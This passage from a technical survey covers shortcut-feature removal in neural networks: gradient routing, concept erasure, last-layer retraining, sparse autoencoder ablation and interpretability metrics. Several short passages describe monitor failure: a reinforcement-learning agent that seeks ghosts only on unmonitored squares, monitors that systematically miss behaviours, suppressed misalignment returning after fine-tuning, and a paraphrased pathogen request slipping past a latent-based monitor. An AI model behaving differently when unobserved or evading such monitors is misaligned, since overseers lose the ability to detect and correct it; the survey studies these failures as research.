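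Routing is harder to apply to shortcuts than to knowledge, because the developer has to choose data from which the model learns the unwanted feature and little else. Text about viruses works fairly well, but from a photograph of a waterbird on water, a classifier learns about both the bird and the background. Routing every such photograph would leave only 56 waterbird photographs to train the rest of a Waterbirds classifier. In text, a developer could route single tokens such as "she", but other words would still reveal gender.

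The experiments most similar to shortcut learning involve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to move around a five-by-five grid towards a diamond and away from a ghost. The reward distinguished between the two only when the square reached was monitored, and the network could tell which squares were monitored. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts on monitored squares and seek nearby ghosts on unmonitored ones. Gradient routing trained a separate module for each target, so the researchers could run only the diamond module. With 5% of squares monitored, this performed about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

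*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the procedure to much larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the trained model fixed and routes gradients into added adapters. The monitors in its experiments systematically miss certain kinds of behaviour. This is a harder test of absorption than randomly missing labels, because the unlabelled behaviour may differ from the behaviour that trained the routed part.

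## Checking that the feature is gone and accuracy is intact

A developer who has suppressed a feature needs to know whether the model still uses it and whether the model has lost anything else. Overall accuracy isn't enough to determine either, because it can stay the same whether the edit removed only that feature or had no effect.

### A test procedure

Each test below compares the model before and after the edit, on data that the developer did not use to choose the units.

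| Test | Result that supports the removal | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on average and in every group | The worst group improves and the others lose little | If nothing changes, the edit missed the feature or the model never relied on it. If every group gets worse, the edit removed useful information |
| A new probe trained to detect the feature | Among examples with the same label, the probe does no better than guessing | The activations still carry the feature, although the classifier may not use it |
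| Unrelated tasks | Scores stay within a limit set in advance | The suppressed units also served other purposes |
| Removing the same number of random units | Random removal has much less effect | The effect comes from disturbing the network |
| Repeating everything with new random seeds | The results are similar each time | The result depends on one training run or one SAE |
| Brief retraining on the original biased data | Worst-group accuracy holds | The model can recover the feature from what is left |

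*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives two possible reasons why worst-group accuracy might stay low after the unwanted feature is removed. The remaining features may still encode part of it, or the model may have relied on it so heavily that it can't do the task without it. Training a new probe can help distinguish these cases, since the probe should detect the unwanted feature only in the first. In the second, the classifier needs to be retrained.

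Setting limits in advance stops a developer from excusing damage afterwards. *AbsTopK* counts the removal of hazardous knowledge as successful only if accuracy on general knowledge questions stays above 0.99. For one of their Waterbirds edits, Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by at most 4%.

Results from small groups need a statistical test. Suppose an edit corrects 12 predictions in a group of 100 images and spoils 4. If each change were equally likely to be a correction or an error, at least 12 of the 16 would be corrections only 3.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the exact McNemar test, which *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies to its ablations. The test accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. Measuring variation between training runs requires runs with new seeds, and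 Chanin's repeated runs of the spurious correlation removal score show how misleading a single run can be.

### Why some groups can get worse

Accuracy can fall in some groups even when the edit worked as intended. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a linear classifier that combines one wanted feature with several shortcuts. Each feature adds its weight to a total if it points to the correct label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right when this total, the margin, is positive.

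Suppose the bird has a weight of 2, the background 2.5, and a watermark on the photograph 1. The table gives the margin in each group, assuming the bird always points to the correct label.

| Shortcuts that mislead | No removal | Watermark removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Background only | 0.5 | **−0.5** | 3 | 2 |
| Watermark only | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
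| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

When only the background is misleading, the margin is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the classifier is right only because of the watermark. Removing the watermark lowers the margin to −0.5 and makes the classifier wrong. The worst group's margin still improves, from −1.5 to −0.5.

In this idealised case, that improvement wouldn't show up in worst-group accuracy, because the classifier is wrong in the worst group both before and after. The developer would see only that another group had failed. With real images, margins vary within each group, so some predictions in the worst group would probably become correct.

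Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. A group goes from being classified correctly to incorrectly exactly when the removed shortcut was helping it and the group's margin was no larger than that shortcut's weight. Every group is classified correctly once the wanted feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Removing the background alone is enough here, because the wanted feature has a weight of 2 and the remaining shortcuts total 1, so a developer should start with the strongest shortcut.

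The weights come from training. In the logistic regression version of the model, the features are independent of each other once the label is known, and a feature that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training data contributes

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} .$$

Contributions of 2, 2.5 and 1 correspond to agreement in 88%, 92% and 73% of examples.

Alavi studies edits to the training data, such as replacing backgrounds at random, rather than edits to activations. Training on such data gives the randomised shortcut a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Zeroing the feature in a trained logistic classifier should therefore have the same effect, though this is an inference and not one of the paper's results. Deep networks may behave differently, because edited training data can also change what their earlier layers represent.

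The deep network experiments, which also edited the training images, mostly agreed with the theory. In one, a ResNet-50 classified birds in photographs where both the background and a watermark were shortcuts. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with a randomised watermark and 98.2% with both.

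In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Alavi trained it with every combination of shortcuts randomised and measured how each further removal changed accuracy in each group. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. A group's accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points when the newly removed shortcut had been helping it and another shortcut still misled it.

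Further removals were predicted to have no effect on groups in which every misleading shortcut had already been randomised, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. Most of the loss came from images in which the animal was hard to recognise and the model had needed the remaining shortcuts to classify it correctly. Removing a shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy even when no other shortcut is misleading.

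### What a fresh probe can show

The probe has to be new because one trained before the edit is fitted to the feature's old form. Even a new probe measures only whether the activations contain the feature. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, where gender is the shortcut. They used GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy reached 86.3%, but a probe could still detect gender with 92.5% accuracy.

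The wanted label can also reveal the unwanted feature. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Let $\beta$ be the share of waterbirds among photographs with water, minus their share among photographs without it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that someone who knows only the species can reach an AUROC of

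$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2} .$$

In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of photographs with water show a waterbird, compared with about 2% of those without. A probe for water could therefore score 0.92 on data with this mix even if the activations encoded only the species. Testing the probe separately on waterbirds and landbirds avoids this problem.

The right type of probe depends on what reads the edited activations. If only a linear classifier reads them, a linear probe tests for the information that classifier could use. If several more layers follow, they may recover a feature that a linear probe misses, so the developer should also try a small nonlinear network as a probe.

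### Linear concept erasure as a baseline

A developer with labels for the unwanted feature may not need a sparse autoencoder. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which makes the average activations equal for examples with and without the feature while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear predictor of the feature can then do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the method. The method requires labels only for fitting.

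Let $a$ be the activations, with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $c$ be their covariance with the feature. For a feature that is either present or absent, and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$a' = a - c\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c} .$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of the feature, scaled so that subtracting it along $c$ makes the covariance with the feature exactly zero.

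In the toy layer from earlier, water lies along (0.6, 0.8) and webbed feet along (0, 1). Suppose that water appears in half of the photographs, independently of webbed feet, and that no beaks are present. A photograph with both features has the activations (0.6, 1.8), and one with only webbed feet has (0, 1). LEACE maps both to (0.3, 1.4), so water no longer affects the activations, and webbed feet keep their full effect. A simple projection, which removes everything along the water direction, would have weakened the effect of webbed feet.

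The result is worse when the two features are correlated. Suppose webbed feet appear in 80% of photographs with water and 20% of those without. LEACE then subtracts part of the webbed feet direction too, because webbed feet help to predict water. Up to a constant, the reading for webbed feet becomes:

| | No water | Water |
|---|---|---|
| No webbed feet | 0 | −0.6 |
| Webbed feet | 1 | 0.4 |

The average reading is 0.2 both with and without water, so a linear probe for water does no better than guessing. But among photographs with the same feet, water always lowers the reading by 0.6. A developer who looked only at the overall probe would wrongly conclude that the water feature had been removed.

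He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an edit removed all differences due to water within each species, leaving average activations $m_1$ for waterbirds and $m_0$ for landbirds. The averages with and without water would then differ by

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0) .$$

This is zero only if species is unrelated to background or the edit has made the average activations of the two species equal. When species and background are correlated, no edit can equalise the backgrounds' average activations both overall and within each species while keeping the two species' averages different. A developer can avoid this conflict by fitting LEACE on balanced data.

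He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. They found that in every model, information about the unwanted attribute remained among images with the same label. They also tried to hide whether patients in chest X-rays had a chest tube, while keeping the activations useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the tube was harder to predict from the activations than from the diagnosis alone, but it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version of LEACE, which equalises the averages within each label instead, recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE and left about as much unwanted information within labels.

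*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another variant, SPLINCE, which also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the wanted label. By the argument above, SPLINCE must leave differences within labels when the two features are correlated.

Nonlinear erasure removes more of the feature but tends to reduce accuracy more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) controls the strength of its edit by limiting how many dimensions remain. On the biographies, with 200 dimensions, a classifier could still detect gender with 83.7% accuracy, and accuracy on profession was 77.5%. With 50 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 69.9% and profession accuracy to 72.6%.

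How much accuracy is lost depends on the method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one, Obliviator, on activations from a LLaMA language model. When accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to about 63%, accuracy at predicting profession was about 81% with the new method and 66% to 74% with Obliviator, even though the new method used no profession labels.

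These figures can't be compared directly with SHIFT's results on the biographies. SHIFT's results measure what one classifier uses, while the erasure papers apply a stricter test by measuring what a new classifier can recover. A fair comparison would apply LEACE and SAE ablation to the same activations and run both tests on each.

### Retraining the last layer, as a test and as an alternative

Brief retraining shows whether a model would learn the shortcut again. A version that needs little compute freezes the edited layers and trains a new last layer on the original biased data. When Deng and colleagues did this with the layers of their GroupDRO model on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they got with the layers of an ordinarily trained network. The original GroupDRO classifier had avoided the shortcut, but its layers did little to stop a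 new last layer from learning it.

They then added a penalty to GroupDRO training on the distance, within each class, between the average activations of images of men and images of women. Worst-group accuracy with a new biased last layer rose to 64.1%, and the gender probe's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. The penalty therefore made the shortcut harder to relearn but did not remove all gender information from the activations. Deng and colleagues caution that the new last layer could also do badly for other reasons, such as a change in how clearly the activations represent hair colour.

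SHIFT did well on a similar test, in which retraining its classifier on the biased biographies raised worst-group accuracy. But retraining only the last layer can't show what the earlier layers would relearn. The misalignment that BLOCK-EM had suppressed returned after longer fine-tuning, so a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model should also retrain the earlier layers when testing it.

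Retraining the last layer on balanced data, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does, is also a strong alternative to suppressing features. Several recent papers report worst-group accuracies of about 90% for DFR on Waterbirds. The method works only if the developer has examples that contradict the shortcut.

| Source | DFR with minority groups | DFR without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) | 89.7% | 48.2% |
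| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) | 90.7% | 15.1% |

In the first of these papers, ordinary training without minority groups reached 46.4%, so DFR added almost nothing. The two papers' results without minority groups differ greatly, which shows that these scores depend heavily on the experimental setup.

DFR also needs a network that already represents the wanted feature. When Alavi retrained only the last layer on edited images, accuracy reached 95.7% on the worst group of bird photographs, where the network had been pretrained on a large image collection. It reached only 19.0% on the cats and dogs, where the network had been trained from scratch with the shortcuts present. Suppressing latents would probably fail there too, because it can't add a feature that the network never learned.

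Direct comparisons of DFR with SAE ablation are mixed. Ahsan and colleagues' muting beat DFR on skin lesions with ResNet-50 when labels were scarce, but DFR did better on Waterbirds with AlexNet. Unlike SAE ablation, DFR doesn't edit the activations, so a new classifier trained on them can still use the shortcut. When Deng and colleagues trained a new last layer on biased data, on top of the other layers of their DFR model, worst-group accuracy was 42.2%.

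When no examples contradict the shortcut, changing the earlier layers may work better than either method. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto random backgrounds and trained an image model to represent each object the same way on every background. A classifier trained on this model's output exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Their method requires cut-out images of the objects, but about 50 were enough for nearly the best result.

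### Removals that did less than expected

A random control is informative only if the random latents are about as active as the chosen ones, because removing rarely active latents changes little. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* matched its controls by how often and how strongly the latents activate. In one task, removing nine chosen latents lowered a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while accuracy after removing matched sets averaged 93.6% over 20 trials. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also matched its controls by activation strength, and found that removing the control latents had almost no effect on the outputs it measured.

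Removing selected latents can lower accuracy more than removing random ones and still have a small effect. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed the 50 latents with the largest weights in an action classifier. Accuracy fell from 19.1% to 16.3%, compared with 19.2% after removing 50 random latents. With an SAE trained to keep its latents consistent over time, removing 10 latents lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The effect of removing a given number of latents therefore depends on how the SAE spreads information across its latents.

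Removing a single latent may not change any predictions. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Zeroing the latent across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, while zeroing a random latent lowered it by almost nothing. The predicted class never changed. These figures are relative to the SAE's unedited reconstruction, so they exclude any damage from the reconstruction.

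Blurring the area around each patch had a much larger effect, changing 22.0% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. The classifier therefore did use those parts of the image, but no single latent carried all the information in them. Blurring removes every feature in the area at once, so it can't show how much the chosen latent contributed. Sharma also selected the latents for their themes rather than their effect on the output, so other latents might have mattered more.

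Counting changed predictions can miss a real effect when several features support the same answer. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight redundant shortcuts, altering any one of them rarely changed a prediction because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the classifier's margin found all eight. Developers should record changes in scores as well as predictions, and remove related latents together.

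A list of latents that works with one SAE may not carry over to another. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, in each of three settings with the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each sampled latent with the one in another SAE whose direction matched it best, overall, in a one-to-one pairing. Li then ablated each of the two separately and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output, $\delta$ for the first latent and $\delta'$ for its match. The removal carried over if

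$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25 ,$$

with the sums taken over 500 images. A match that produces the same change at half the size just passes.

The removal carried over for 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs in the three settings. It carried over for none of them when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the successes weren't accidental. Combining several latents from the second SAE hardly helped, raising the number of successes in the best setting from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560.

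Similar directions aren't enough, because the two latents can be active on different parts of an image. Li found that a cheaper comparison at the edited layer predicted most outcomes. If $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the mismatch is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

Two equally strong latents with both cosines at 0.9 have a mismatch of 0.38, so they would fail at a limit of 0.25 even though they look very similar. With that limit, the rule was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting.

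A failed match means that a developer who retrains the SAE can't reuse the old list of latents. They have to choose the latents again for each seed and compare the corrected classifiers by their accuracy in every group. The second SAE might still be able to remove the same shortcut, which Li's results don't rule out because Li sampled latents without regard to what they represent and didn't test classifiers with shortcuts.

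## What sparsity does to interpretability

SHIFT depended on people being able to tell what each latent represents. Sparsity makes this easier up to a point, but part of the apparent gain depends on how researchers measure interpretability.

### How researchers measure interpretability

The most direct way to measure interpretability is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask how easily they can interpret it. In Marks and colleagues' study, people rated the important latents much more interpretable than the important neurons. Ratings take time to collect and usually cover only the strongest activations, so a latent that responds strongly to water and weakly to glass would seem to represent only water.

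Automated scoring covers thousands of latents. One language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description, and a second uses the description to predict the latent's activations on new examples. The score depends on which new examples are chosen. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. If the test text mentions neither, a description that covers only Socrates gets a perfect score, because the second model correctly predicts that the latent stays inactive throughout.

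In their alternative, the second model ranks three examples that have low, medium and high activations. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct description with one that swapped the medium and high activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 when the model predicted strength on a fixed scale, and for at most 22 when it predicted only whether the latent was active.

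A third approach counts the units or connections that a behaviour needs. Researchers remove as much of the network as they can while preserving the behaviour, and call what remains a circuit. A small circuit is quicker to study, but its units may still be hard to interpret, and it may produce the right answer in a different way from the full network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the second problem in a toy model with known logic. Cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's layers, replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps that gave the same answers.

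### How many latents should be active

According to Zhao's geometric argument, sparsity helps because it rules out most ways of mixing features. Suppose each photograph shows either water or a beak. Representing a photograph takes one active latent if each feature has its own latent, but at least two if both latents mix the features, so a sparsity penalty favours the unmixed pair.

The argument fails for features that nearly always occur together, such as reeds and water, because using one latent for both is sparser than using two. Allowing very few active latents also forces the autoencoder to leave out features that contribute little to the reconstruction.

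Balagansky and colleagues found that ordinary top-k and batch top-k autoencoders tended to get lower automated interpretability scores with 128 active latents than with 32. Their single autoencoder, trained for every level up to 128, scored almost the same at both levels. A different training loss can therefore offset much of the decline. They tested only Gemma-2-2B and say that studies with people are still needed.

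### Adding a soft penalty to a hard threshold

Top-k autoencoders need no sparsity penalty, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found that adding one can make their latents more interpretable. Let $u$ be the latents' activations before the top-k selection and $z$ the activations after it. They tested two penalties separately:

$$\|u - z\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|u\|_1}{\|u\|_2},$$

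where $\|u\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. If $u$ is (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0) and $k$ is 2, the first penalty is 0.9, the activation that top-k discards. It discourages a latent from responding weakly to inputs where it isn't needed, without shrinking the activations selected for that input. The second penalty is 6.4/4.37 = 1.47. It would be 1 if only one latent were active, and halving every activation wouldn't change it. Both penalties ignore latents that no image in the batch selects, because pushing those towards zero could stop them from ever activating again.

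The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. The table shows average scores on ImageNet over three training runs, with 32, 64 and 128 active latents.

| Image model | Top-k alone | With penalty on discarded activations | With ratio penalty |
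|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 / 0.464 / 0.424 | 0.526 / 0.505 / 0.444 | 0.503 / 0.483 / 0.432 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 / 0.576 / 0.560 | 0.594 / 0.591 / 0.580 | 0.586 / 0.575 / 0.561 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 / 0.239 / 0.155 | 0.474 / 0.309 / 0.193 | 0.414 / 0.289 / 0.164 |

Penalising discarded activations raised the interpretability score in every case, though only slightly for SigLIP2. Reducing the number of active latents from 128 to 32 raised the score more than adding a penalty at 128 did, but it made the reconstructions worse. For CLIP, explained variance fell from 87% to 78%. The penalties barely worsened the reconstructions, partly because the researchers chose penalty strengths that preserved their quality.

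They also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. With the supervised model and 32 active latents, the first penalty raised purity from 24% to 38%. Purity is less suitable for finding shortcuts. For example, a latent for water backgrounds may be obvious to a person but have low purity because it is active on many species of bird.

### Mixing and duplication in the strongest latents

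Most scores give every latent equal weight, although a few latents account for much of the activation. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input. They then applied their ranking test to over 28,000 latents from more than 600 autoencoders.

Rankings were correct an average of 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was absent in about a third of the autoencoders, but it persisted with longer descriptions, other language models and latents matched by how often they activate. The table shows the results for each design.

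| Design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Top-k | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Batch top-k | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |

The top-k designs have the largest gaps, but this doesn't show that selecting the largest activations causes them. The gated and JumpReLU autoencoders had many active latents under their default settings, and Zhang and Wang suggest that this may explain why these two designs showed no deficit. Sparser autoencoders also tended to concentrate more activation in a few latents. On GPT-2, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and design.

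Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average.

Some of these duplicates have similar directions but are active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one autoencoder, a latent for "the" was active 316 times in a sample and a latent for possessives such as "whose" 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either latent's direction to the activations at equal strength had nearly the same effect on the model's output. Suppressing one such latent would therefore leave the same direction available in other contexts. Searching for latents with similar directions would help find the rest.

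### Feature absorption

Feature absorption can also let part of a feature survive removal. It occurs when a general latent stays inactive on some inputs that contain its feature, because a more specific latent represents the feature there.

Suppose a layer represents water along (1, 0) and the additional properties of a lake along (0, 1). A photograph of the sea produces (1, 0), and one of a lake produces (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe the lake with a water latent and a lake latent, each at strength 1. But it could also give the lake latent a direction that includes some of the water, for example

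$$\frac{(\delta,\; 1)}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the water absorbed. The lake latent then has strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the water latent has strength $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the L1 norm falls as $\delta$ rises.

| Share absorbed | Water latent on a lake | Lake latent on a lake | L1 norm | Lake activations after removing the water latent |
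|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | (0.5, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

With full absorption, removing the water latent erases the water from photographs of the sea but leaves photographs of lakes unchanged, so a classifier could still use lakes as a shortcut to "waterbird". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features in such a hierarchy, absorption can lower the sparsity loss while preserving perfect reconstruction, provided the specific feature sometimes occurs. This means the sparsity penalty encourages absorption.

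In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption by disrupting the patterns in which words occur together. They replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, then trained Matryoshka autoencoders on the resulting activations. The table shows their absorption score, where 100 is best.

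| Active latents | Pythia-160M, ordinary | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped at every sparsity level on Pythia, but on Gemma it helped only with 20 or 40 active latents. On both models, allowing 40 active latents instead of 20 reduced absorption more than masking did. Stronger masking reduced absorption further on Pythia but also worsened reconstruction. Very few active latents encourage absorption and very many tend to lower interpretability scores, so a developer has reason to avoid both extremes.

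### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

A network can also have sparse weights, meaning that most of them are zero. Each unit then has few connections, though it may be active on every input. Sparse activations leave only a few units active on each input, but each of those may still affect every unit in the next layer. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights guarantee few connections between features if one treats the network's own units as the features.

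In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained weight-sparse language models on Python code. After each training step, they applied a top-k threshold to the weights, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix and setting the rest to zero. They tightened this threshold gradually until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited non-zero activations to about one in four at each location.

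For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a target level, with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on that task.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

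A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low number of connections.

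Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse language models. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both circuit size and ability, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, so they also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. In an early test, changing the quotation-mark feature in a sparse model made the dense one much more likely to choose the other type of mark.

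Removing weights after training takes less compute but doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct clusters, but the circuits for individual classes contained slightly more units. The average circuit used 15.0% of all units in the original model, and pruning raised this by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in the main comparison. The circuits had fewer connections only because pruning had removed connections everywhere. Gao and colleagues' models process text and are much sparser, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

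### Whether the circuits and descriptions are real

Small circuits can be misleading even in networks trained with sparse weights. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main finding on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The researcher then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting the correct pronoun. The search had apparently assembled a mechanism that the full model didn't use.

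In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun matching the first of two names in a sentence. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the resulting circuits relied on this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

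These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse weights. The researcher mostly set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and says that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful. One commenter on the post suggests removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other units, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination of removals.

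Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. If the first restoration reverses 80% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and the second reverses 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

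| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new text sample | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover non-zero weights only. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably interpretable weights, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. Descriptions also need testing on new text, because nearly all of Pythia's apparent successes disappeared there.

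### The sceptical case

Interpretability scores are useful to a developer only if they lead to better results in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team deprioritised fundamental research on them. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods across many detection tasks. They call earlier successes, including Marks and colleagues' work removing bias from classifiers, promising but limited to single examples with baselines of varying rigour.

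These results apply most directly to features that a developer already has labels for, because a linear probe needs labels to learn from. They are weaker evidence against using an autoencoder to discover a shortcut nobody has thought to label. But the advantage of autoencoders over neurons is also disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. This weakens the case for autoencoders based on sparsity alone, though it doesn't mean that each neuron is as easy to interpret as a latent.

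In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) question whether the latents' meanings are stable. In their main example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates latents related to pathogens, but a paraphrase of it activates latents related to workplace culture. A monitor that read only the latents would block the first request and allow the second.

The table compares the lists of the 20 most active latents before and after sentences were reworded. Overlap is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, averaged over layers.

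| Model | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.54 means the lists share about 14 of their 20 latents, while 0.13 means they share about five. Stability therefore varies greatly between models, and the autoencoders also differ in design and training.

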